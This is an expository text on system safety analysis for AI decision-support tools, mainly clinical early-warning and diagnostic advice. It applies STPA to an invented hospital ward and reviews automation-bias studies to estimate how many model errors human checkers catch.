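A *loss* is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the ward, the main loss is a patient's death or serious harm. Another is staff exhaustion. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) included this loss when applying STPA to the software that gives alerts and advice to clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Exhausted clinicians leave, and too few staff may remain to provide acceptable care.

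A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The ward has at least two:

- A patient who is getting worse goes without the checks or treatment he needs.
- Staff spend so much time on false alarms that other patients have to wait.

"The model gives a wrong score" is only one possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name components this early tend to overlook other causes. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "a patient who is getting worse must get the necessary checks". They can add a fallback in case the constraint is not met, such as "someone must notice while treatment can still work".

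The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what directs whom, and what information comes back. Commands point down and feedback points up. In words, the ward's diagram might read:

- The hospital's safety committee sets the thresholds, the check intervals and the staffing. Its feedback is incident reports.
- The model and its display sort patients into colours and set the time of the next check. Their feedback is the readings that staff enter.
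- The nurse checks patients, calls the doctor and can bring a check forward. The nurse's feedback is the colours on the screen and what is visible at the bedside during a visit.
- The night doctor examines and treats patients. The doctor's feedback comes from the nurse's calls and from those examinations.

The diagram can reveal weaknesses before any further analysis. The nurse is allowed to bring a check forward but sees no number that would give a reason to. The committee hears about patients who came to harm, but not about those whose scores were too low and who recovered anyway, so it cannot tell how often the display hides an error. Thomas and colleagues found a similar gap at Veterans Affairs, where the team that maintained the alerts learned that one was broken mainly when a clinician chose to report it.

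### Four ways an action can be unsafe

Analysts then ask when each command in the diagram would create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of *unsafe control action*, which they say cover every possibility. The table applies them to three of the ward's control actions.

| Control action | Not taken | Taken in the wrong situation | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
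|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sets the check interval | It sets none for a patient who has just arrived from another ward | It sets six hours for a patient who needs hourly checks | It sets one hour, but long after the patient began to get worse | It ends hourly checks after one good reading, while the patient is still unstable |
| Nurse calls the doctor | The nurse does not call when a patient needs urgent assessment | The nurse calls the only doctor to a stable patient while another is getting worse | The nurse calls after the patient has lost consciousness | Does not apply, since a call is a single act |
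| Committee changes the alarm threshold | It keeps the old threshold when the ward starts to take sicker patients | It lowers the threshold when nurses have no time for more alarms | It changes the threshold before it has told the night staff | Does not apply |

Each entry describes the actual condition of the patient or ward, not what anyone believes about it. Analysts consider beliefs in the next step, as causes. They keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, such as a nurse who should notice the problem, because STPA is based on the worst case, in which the nurse does not notice.

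Every entry also implies a design rule, such as that the model must not schedule checks every six hours for a patient who needs them hourly. Engineers can sometimes guarantee such a rule in conventional software, but any model that estimates risk from incomplete data will break it for some patients. The hospital therefore has to give someone the means to catch those cases, and the analysis has to cover that person as carefully as the model.

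### Four scenarios that start from a minor error

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Thomas and colleagues look for causes in the controller's decisions, the feedback it receives, the path its commands take, and the process it controls. A controller may be a person, a program or an organisation.

Controllers base their decisions on their picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model or, in a person, a mental model. An operator's picture can be false because the information was wrong, came late or never came, because the operator misread or ignored correct information, or because the designers did not provide the information. In each of the following ward scenarios, a minor error leads to a false picture.

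The original accident is an example of designers not providing information, because the screen showed a green label and hid the score, which was one point too low.

In another scenario, the information is out of date. At 22:00 an assistant measures a faster breathing rate but types it into the free-text notes. The model uses the rate from 18:00 and gives a score of 3, which was correct four hours earlier. The screen does not show when staff took each reading, so the nurse assumes the score is current. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar problem in practice, where clinicians may overestimate how well the software searches free text. If they enter a drug only as text, the software may not warn them that it interacts with another drug.

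The nurse may also disbelieve correct information. For several weeks, the model gives some stable patients a 5 instead of a 4, and each error causes one needless assessment. When a patient really scores 5, the nurse thinks the alarm is probably false and finishes the medicine round first. At Veterans Affairs, clinicians might distrust alerts because earlier rule changes had produced incorrect ones. Alerts about dangerous and trivial problems could also look the same.

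Finally, an operator's correct action can have no effect. The software scores a patient correctly at 7 but lists him under the ward he left that afternoon. The nurse presses "call doctor", and the call goes to the doctor on his old ward, who has gone home. No confirmation appears, and the nurse believes help is on the way. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar case in which a clinician orders a treatment from a department that cannot provide it and does not find out that the order was not carried out.

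A more accurate model would produce fewer wrong scores, but it would not fix the old reading or the misdirected call. To address those, the system needs to show when each reading was taken and confirm that a doctor has accepted the call.

The study at Veterans Affairs also found that the software may skip some checks without warning when the servers are overloaded. A clinician who sees no alert cannot tell whether the software found no problem or skipped the check. The alerts there come from thousands of written rules, but a hospital could have the same problem with a machine-learning model.

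Many of the study's scenarios came from interviews with experts. STPA organised their knowledge and traced separate complaints to shared causes, such as nobody being responsible for a rule once it was in use. It is less clear how many of the problems it found were new to everyone at the department. Thomas and colleagues also say their lists are not exhaustive.

### Looking closely at each exchange between person and machine

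To write scenarios about an AI model, analysts need to know how such models tend to go wrong. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer prompts for this. They describe the operator and the machine as each running a loop of observing the situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting. The two loops run in parallel, possibly at very different speeds. Analysts draw both loops in one diagram, mark every point where one loop passes something to the other, and ask what could go wrong there.

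For information that passes from the machine to the person, they ask about six properties:

- accuracy: how likely is an acceptable output?
- bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern, for example in one group of patients?
- variability: does the same input always produce the same output?
- stability: can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- uncertainty: how does the system handle doubtful inputs, and does it report how confident it is in its output?
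- robustness: does performance decline gradually, or suddenly, near the limits of the conditions the designers had in mind?

The ward's score would do badly on stability. On the NEWS2 chart, a breathing rate of 20 adds no points and a rate of 21 to 24 adds two. With the ward's 15-second count, five breaths give a rate of 20 and six give 24. If the patient's other readings add up to 3, one more breath raises the total from 3 to 5, and the patient goes from a green label to needing urgent assessment. The designer could keep the urgent label on until two readings in a row are lower. The label would then switch back and forth less often, but staff would make some unnecessary checks.

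Analysts also ask whether people will use the output as the designer intended. People may misuse it by relying on it where they should not, or stop using it altogether. Analysts then adapt each general type of failure to the system at hand and trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary air traffic system in which an AI recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the sequence. Two possible failures are instability, when the recommended sequence keeps changing, and a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. The downstream effect of the second failure is that the controller loses time and gains nothing from the AI. If this happens often, the controller may start to ignore the recommendations or accept them without understanding them. The upstream cause may be unusual data or the first failure, a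 sequence that changes with every small update. If instability is the cause, a clearer explanation on the screen would not solve the problem.

The example is hypothetical, but it draws on a missed chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency in 2023. Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for the tracing step because systems differ, so two teams could trace the same failure to different causes. They also did not test whether the prompts help analysts find more hazards. The prompts are most useful as a checklist for the last step of STPA, where an analyst might otherwise write only "the model is wrong".

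### The work around the software

A control structure can include only what the analysts know about. If nobody has told them that assistants type readings into the notes, they will not think of the scenario with the old reading. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) examines how often developers study the work around a new system. It reviews 22 demonstrator projects from a safety programme at the University of York, including seven in health and social care and three in shipping.

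Only one project, which prepared an AI platform for the Welsh Ambulance Service, used a method to understand the wider work system: the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model. The team observed and interviewed people, and organised its findings under six headings: people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, physical environment and external environment. On the invented ward, analysts using these headings would ask who counts the breaths, how many patients each nurse has and whether the nurse can see the beds from the screen.

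Preston and colleagues infer that many of the other projects would have benefited from such a study. One of their examples is intensive care, where autonomous technology could take nurses away from the bedside and so remove a source of feedback that no one had thought of as part of the system. A nurse who comes to adjust a pump can also see whether the patient is pale or confused, and the software may not receive that information.

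In their shipping examples, the wider system includes the ports, docking crews, maintenance and navigation services that an autonomous ship depends on. It also includes relations between ship owners and cargo owners, which autonomous cargo vessels could disrupt. Operators who move ashore to supervise several ships may lose skills and situation awareness, or have too much information to take in. An analysis that covered only the ship and its software could miss problems such as a docking crew expecting someone on the bridge to answer the radio.

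The review is better evidence of what developers do than of the harm caused by what they leave out, because Preston and colleagues judged the projects afterwards and did not show that any had missed a particular hazard. Some of the other 21 projects did consider the people involved. Three used STPA, for road vehicles, quarrying machines and factory robots that work beside people, and many consulted users or other interested parties. Still, a hospital that buys an AI system should not assume that the developer has studied a ward like the hospital's own.

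### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, while using much less time and far fewer resources. The published evidence is stronger for the additional causes than for the savings in time and resources.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analysed the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system. They worked in three groups of seven, and each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, with a different method for each system. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it.

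| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Share of all types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The students, who were beginners, found about 36 per cent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but STPA took 23 per cent longer, so they found only about 10 per cent more per minute. The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods was counted twice. There was no complete list of requirements to compare with, so the shares cover only what the students found, and the experiment cannot show how many requirements all three methods missed.

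Two studies that MIT lists among its publications involved professionals. Jamal, Arif and colleagues (2022) gave a real industrial system to two expert teams, without telling them that its flaws had already caused costly incidents. One team used STPA and the other used HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from the intended operation. The STPA team made recommendations that would have prevented the incidents, but the HAZOP team did not. This blind comparison covered only one system. In 2021, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used STPA to find design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, and considered it a suitable complement to the Commission's existing work. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, was an author of both studies.

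The review by Hindmarsh and colleagues includes a 2016 study that applied both FMEA and STPA to a form of high-precision radiotherapy. FMEA produced 132 ways to fail, eight of which the team rated as high risk. STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios, with no ranking. The totals are not comparable, because one way to fail may cover several scenarios. A department could start with the eight high-risk failures from FMEA, but it would still have to choose which STPA scenarios to address first. Hindmarsh and colleagues also found that the remedies in the studies they reviewed tended to add to staff workload, so a new check for every scenario could itself become a hazard on a busy ward.

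### Analysts, unknown interactions and missing probabilities

The results of these methods depend on who does the analysis. The four kinds of unsafe control action may be complete, but analysts still have to think of the situations that make an action unsafe. Leveson and Thomas use the ferry example to criticise older methods, but it also shows this limit in STPA. Analysts using STPA would ask when it would be wrong to disable a moving car. A team from the islands of Washington might think of ferries, but a team elsewhere might think only of tow trucks. Leveson and Thomas also note that a control structure does not normally show purely physical relationships, such as how a fire would spread from one part to the next.

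Defenders of STPA reply that a structured search misses less than an unstructured one. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers see gaps. This makes it easier to check whether analysts have considered every link in the diagram, but it cannot identify links missing from the diagram. A hospital can reduce the risk of missing links by including people who do the work, such as night nurses and assistants, and by revisiting the diagram when an incident or near miss reveals something new.

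STPA also gives no probabilities, which Leveson and Thomas regard as a strength. They argue that metal fatigue follows statistical patterns but software and people do not, so a probability for a design flaw or a human decision would be misleading. They prefer to remove unsafe behaviour wherever possible, regardless of how likely it is. For teams that have to set priorities, a 2021 MIT thesis by Gregorian and Yoo ranks the findings by how effective the available remedies are instead of by likelihood.

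The objection to probabilities is convincing for a flaw that nobody has found yet, but weaker for an AI model that scores thousands of patients, because a hospital can count how often the model is wrong. It can also count how often staff type readings into the notes, and test how often nurses notice a score that is too low. The hospital could use these figures to decide which of the ward's four scenarios to deal with first, but not to find a fifth.

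## Estimating how many errors get past the person checking

A hospital that knows how often its model is wrong, and how often its nurses notice, can estimate how many errors will reach patients. If the ward's model gets 20 of 1,000 scores wrong, 2 errors will get through if nurses catch 90 per cent of them, and 16 will get through if they catch 20 per cent.

The number of errors that get through is:

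cases × model's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate depends on the share of outputs the operator examines and the share of wrong outputs the operator recognises among them. Suppose a nurse examines a quarter of the scores, picked at random, and recognises 80 per cent of the wrong ones among them. The catch rate is then 20 per cent. If the nurse recognised every wrong score examined, the rate would rise only to 25 per cent, because three-quarters of the wrong scores would still go unexamined. If the nurse instead had enough time to examine every score, it would rise to 80 per cent.

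### Why multiplying two error rates gives the wrong answer

Suppose a hospital tests an AI model and its clinicians separately, and finds that the model errs in 2 per cent of cases and clinicians working without it err in 30 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.6 per cent, or 6 cases in 1,000 in which both are wrong. This holds only if the model and the clinicians err independently. A case that is hard for the model, such as a faint tumour, may also be hard for the clinician, and the model's advice can change the clinician's judgement. If clinicians err in 80 per cent of cases after seeing wrong advice, both are wrong in 16 cases in 1,000 instead of 6.

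Checkers may miss more of an AI's errors when they see its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71 per cent without the prompts but only 39 per cent with them. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the reader's unaided miss rate would therefore assume that the reader misses 29 per cent of these cancers, but with the prompts the reader missed 61 per cent. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the exact figures may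 not apply to routine screening.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. So if a hospital adds a second human checker who sees the first one's opinion before forming their own, it also cannot multiply error rates to estimate how many errors get through.

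### The error rate at which advice stops helping

Right advice improves some decisions and wrong advice spoils others, so there is a model error rate at which the two effects cancel out. Four quantities are needed to find it:

- *e*, the share of cases in which the advice is wrong
- *u*, the operator's accuracy unaided
- *a*, the operator's accuracy with right advice
- *b*, the operator's accuracy with wrong advice

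The operator's average accuracy with the advice is (1 − e)a + eb. At break-even, this equals the unaided accuracy:

(1 − e)a + eb = u

a − e(a − b) = u

e* = (a − u) / (a − b)

Below e*, operators make fewer errors with the advice than without it. Above e*, they make more.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard grades that help doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI, though the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.

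The researchers did not measure unaided accuracy, as Diagnostic Imaging notes in *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, so the calculation needs an assumption. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 70 per cent of the time on their own, the break-even error rate is (79.7 − 70) / (79.7 − 19.8), or about 16 per cent. With 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 cases, their average accuracy would be about 62 per cent, worse than with no advice. With 2 per cent wrong, it would be about 79 per cent if nothing else changed.

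The assumption matters a great deal, as the table shows for all three groups in the experiment.

| Average experience with mammography | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Break-even if unaided accuracy is 70% | If it is 75% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 16% | 8% | None |
| 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 33% | 20% | 6% |

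"None" means the advice would not help even if it were always right. For the least experienced group, each extra point of unaided accuracy lowers the break-even by about 1.7 points. A hospital that has not measured how its own staff perform without the model cannot tell whether the model's error rate is acceptable.

Each column assumes the same unaided accuracy for every group, so the advice looks safest for experienced radiologists because wrong advice misleads them less. But they are probably more accurate unaided, so it may be fairer to compare novices at 70 per cent with experts at 80 per cent. The break-even error rate is then 16 per cent for novices and 6 per cent for experts, who have less to gain from correct advice.

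The formula also assumes that the cases with wrong advice are no harder than the rest. This was reasonable in the experiment, because the researchers decided which suggestions would be wrong. A real model is more likely to fail on difficult images, which radiologists might also have misread on their own. With separate unaided accuracies for the cases that the model gets right (*r*) and wrong (*w*), the formula becomes:

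e* = (a − r) / ((a − r) + (w − b))

If inexperienced radiologists were 70 per cent accurate on the first kind and 50 per cent on the second, the break-even point would rise from 16 to 24 per cent, because wrong advice would turn fewer correct decisions into wrong ones.

A shipping company can use the same formulas for an AI lookout that classifies vessels at night. It would have to measure how often its own officers follow a wrong label, since the mammography figures don't cover watch officers.

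### Why average accuracy can mislead

The break-even formula gives every wrong decision equal weight. Suppose that 16 of the ward model's 20 errors are scores that are too high, each of which would lead to one needless assessment. The other 4 are scores that are too low, each for a patient who needs urgent care. On one ward, the nurses catch 15 of the high scores and none of the low ones, so 5 errors get through. On another, they catch 8 of the high scores and all 4 low ones, so 8 errors get through. The first ward has the better catch rate, 75 per cent against 60 per cent, but it leaves four patients without the urgent care they need.

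Nurses could easily produce the first ward's pattern. A high score sends someone to the bedside, where the mistake soon becomes apparent, but a low score gives nobody a reason to go. If the hospital considers one patient hidden by a wrongly low score as bad as 50 needless assessments, the first ward's errors add up to 201 units of harm and the second ward's to 8. The figure of 50 is a value judgement, which the hospital has to make openly. Using an average sets the figure at 1 without stating that judgement.

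The break-even error rate also depends on how much harm each error does. With 70 per cent unaided accuracy, right advice prevents about 10 wrong ratings for every 100 mammograms on which it is given, and wrong advice causes about 50. If each wrong rating caused by advice does ten times as much harm as each one prevented would have done, the break-even falls from 16 per cent to about 2 per cent, and a model that is 98 per cent accurate would be barely worth using.

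The direction of an error can also affect the catch rate. Dratsch and colleagues scored how strongly radiologists leaned towards suggestions that were too high, and the average score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Following such a suggestion tends to cause unnecessary tests and worry. The readers in the eye-tracking experiment made the more dangerous mistake of overlooking cancers that the AI had not marked. A hospital therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error that could seriously harm someone.

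### Trials in which clinicians received wrong advice

Several newer trials have tested clinicians with language models, which give advice as fluent text. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the physicians were offered the original advice, and the other half were offered a version in which the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases.

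Physicians given the original advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given some wrong advice. The second figure is an average over three cases with planted errors and three without. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the second group was right in about 62 per cent of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

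The trial is good evidence that wrong advice misleads trained physicians. The model's age matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial does not show that the training was useless, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without the model, so it cannot be used to estimate a break-even error rate.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises a larger experiment that did compare clinicians with their own unaided performance. The 457 participants' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the model was systematically biased, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

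Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, measured all three kinds of accuracy. They gave each of 21 clinicians and trainees the records of four real children and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software underlined relevant behaviour in the notes and suggested a decision. Participants were right in 66.7 per cent of decisions without the software, 62.5 per cent when its suggestion was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures put the break-even below zero, meaning that even advice that was always right would have lowered accuracy.

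The study is too small to support that conclusion. The 40 per cent is four correct decisions out of ten. The abstract highlights that trainees were right 0 per cent of the time when the software was wrong, but this figure is based on only four decisions. A group that catches more than half of such errors in the long run could still miss four in a row by chance.

The researchers had meant to remove any statement of the diagnosis from the records, but in one case they accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not have autism. Of the six participants who saw this suggestion, only two made the right decision, compared with three of the six who worked without the software. Participants were also slightly more confident on average when the software was wrong than when it was right, so a supervisor could not have used their confidence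 to find the mistakes.

A 2026 trial suggests that hospitals can improve the catch rate without changing the model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three cases again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers had derived from three other language models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could be small (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

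All of these participants worked on test cases, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin also report figures from real consultations at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged a language model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. If every harmful recommendation that stayed out of the notes counts as caught, the catch rate was 42 per cent. In 118 consultations, however, the reviewers found that a pre-existing risk had been fully dealt with. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system. Many harmful recommendations got past the clinicians, but there is no evidence that patients were worse off overall.

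### Trials in which advice helped

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest discomfort and answered four questions about risk and treatment. They then saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent among those who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black woman.

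Most of the gain came from the first question, which only 12 per cent of the physicians initially answered correctly. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Averaged over both groups, accuracy rose from 55 per cent to about 73 per cent after the advice. Where clinicians do badly on their own, a model can be wrong quite often and still help. Even if wrong advice would have cut accuracy to 20 per cent, the model could have been wrong about 33 per cent of the time before its advice lowered average accuracy.

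The trial used a single patient, and no group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so reconsidering alone may explain part of the gain. The trial also did not test what happens when the advice is wrong. When Goh and colleagues repeated the first question in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two to three days instead of the emergency department. 62 per cent of the physicians had initially given the same wrong answer, so the later version would sometimes have confirmed their mistake.

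In a second trial from Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians completed a set of diagnostic cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent. The lower figure is probably a poor substitute for the unaided accuracy that the trial by Qazi and colleagues did not measure. By the same estimate as before, physicians in the Qazi trial scored about 62 per cent on the cases with planted errors, so using 42.6 per cent would imply that wrong advice is much better than none. More likely, the cases or the marking differed between the trials. All the numbers in the formula need to come from the same kind of case and the same kind of operator.

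Breast screening provides the strongest evidence of benefit in routine care. A Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with the AI. These results are compatible with the eye-tracking experiment, because the AI's help with other cancers can outweigh its misses if it rarely misses a cancer that radiologists would have found alone. The good overall result therefore does not show that radiologists are good at catching the AI's mistakes.

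### What meta-analyses measure

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Working together tended to bring gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better.

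Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the figures. They drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70 per cent of unaided people. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

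Both results can be true, because a person improves on the AI's accuracy only if they correct more errors than they add by overruling it when it is right. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings to about 20 per cent of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, but gave wrong ratings to about 20 per cent of those with right suggestions. At these rates, if a model erred in 20 of 1,000 cases, the radiologists would correct about 4 errors and add about 200.

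Some clinicians give good AI advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI alone performed better than most of them, but on average its advice did not improve their performance because they discounted it. A hospital that trains staff only to distrust the model could catch a larger share of its errors and still end up with more wrong decisions.

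Hospitals should not use Vaccaro and colleagues' averages to decide whether a particular ward needs a human checker. The experiments varied greatly in their tasks and results, and the 2026 researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The averages also don't account for how serious each error is. A nurse who adds several needless assessments lowers the average accuracy, but may still save a life by finding the one patient with untreated sepsis.

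### A better model may get less checking

The estimates so far treat the catch rate as fixed when the model improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this assumption by giving 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs each, as HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes. Each recruiter had either no AI or one that was 75, 85 or about 99 per cent accurate, and knew roughly how good it was. Those with the 75 per cent AI outperformed those with the 85 per cent AI, spent more time on each application and were less likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically.

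In 100 decisions, the better of these two models makes 15 errors and the worse one makes 25. If recruiters caught 20 per cent of the better model's errors, 12 would get through. Recruiters using the worse model would have to catch more than 52 per cent of its errors to let fewer through. On the ward, assuming a catch rate of 90 per cent, 2 of the model's 20 errors get through. Halving the model's errors to 10 reduces that number only if the catch rate stays above 80 per cent. A hospital that updates its model therefore has to measure the catch rate again.

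Dell'Acqua does not recommend worse models, and a good enough model lets fewer errors through even if nobody checks it. An unchecked model that errs once in 1,000 cases lets one error through, while a model that errs 20 times lets two through if the person checking catches 90 per cent of them. The single error could still be severe, and nobody would be looking for it. Recruitment also differs from nursing and navigation, where a mistake can kill someone and staff may have stronger reasons to stay alert.

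### Experience, rare errors and lack of time

Experienced checkers usually catch more errors, though the evidence comes from small groups. Only five of the 27 radiologists in the mammography experiment were very experienced, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Those five still got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reports that inexperienced radiologists rated the supposed AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, so following it must have seemed sensible to them.

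In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 23 per cent of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63 per cent when they read the same kind of scan without the AI. Very experienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable both times. Experience fully protected these readers from false alarms, but it only partly protected the mammography readers from wrong categories. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a senior colleague will catch every kind of error.

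Catch rates from experiments are hard to apply to real work, where errors are rarer. Researchers plant errors in 30 or 50 per cent of cases to have enough to measure. On the ward, one score in 50 is wrong, and a nurse may work several shifts without seeing an error. People adjust their judgements to what they usually see. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants judged with AI help whether two photographs showed the same face, and their answers became biased when mismatches were less common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold if a reading list contains more cancers than usual. Staff who rarely see the model fail may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than trial participants did.

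Because errors are rare, the real catch rate also takes a long time to measure. A ward needs about 1,000 scores to collect 20 errors. If the nurses catch 18 of them, the observed rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 68 to 99 per cent. In the next 1,000 scores, the nurses could miss an average of fewer than 1 to about 6 errors.

Time pressure reduces the share of outputs an operator can check. A nurse who has 20 minutes and needs 2 minutes per check can examine 10 of 40 scores, which limits the catch rate to 25 per cent if nothing indicates which scores are doubtful. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found automation bias to be more common when people have to decide quickly, including among highly experienced practitioners. The physicians in the trial with planted errors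 had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed much of the wrong advice.

Difficult checks have a similar effect. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an AI more readily as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A nurse who doubts a breathing rate can count the patient's breaths for one minute, but may have no quick way to check a risk estimate that combines 40 readings.

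## Deciding what the operator must be able to see

How quickly an operator can check an output depends largely on what the display shows. A useful display requirement starts from a particular error and specifies what would let the operator catch it. "The display must be transparent" is too vague, because a designer could meet it by adding almost anything to the screen.

### From a possible error to a requirement

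The hazard analysis supplies the errors. For each one that could spread, the design team writes down:

1. the cue that would reveal the error
2. where the cue appears
3. how soon it appears
4. what the operator should do on seeing it

The table applies this to two errors on the invented ward and two at sea.

| Error | Cue | Where | How soon | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is one point too low | "4, urgent from 5", with the source of each reading | On the nurses' station screen, in place of "low risk" | With the score | Counts the patient's breaths for a full minute |
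| The model uses an old breathing rate | The time of the reading, highlighted | Beside the score | As soon as the model uses a reading older than the rest | Takes and enters a new reading |
| A collision-avoidance system loses track of a boat | A "lost" mark and the time since last contact | At the boat's last position on the chart | Within a minute | Searches by eye and radar, and slows down if the boat does not reappear |
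| An officer tries to steer by hand with the autopilot on | "Autopilot on: these controls have no effect" | On the controls | When the officer first moves them | Switches to manual |

A cue has to look different when the error is present and come from a source the error has not affected. The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* failed the second condition. The letters "DR" on the ship's receiver met both conditions, but they were too small and too far from the officer's seat to be useful.

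The team can calculate how soon a cue must appear by taking the time between the error and the last safe moment to act, then subtracting the time the operator needs to check. Suppose a ship at 12 knots loses track of a boat 4 nautical miles ahead, and the officer wants to turn at least 2 miles before reaching the boat's last position. That leaves 10 minutes. If a proper search takes 4 minutes, the officer has to notice the cue within 6 minutes. If the system loses the boat at 2.5 miles, only 2.5 minutes remain, which is less than the search takes. No display can give the officer enough time in that case, so the system itself would have to slow the ship or keep steering clear of the place where it last detected the boat.

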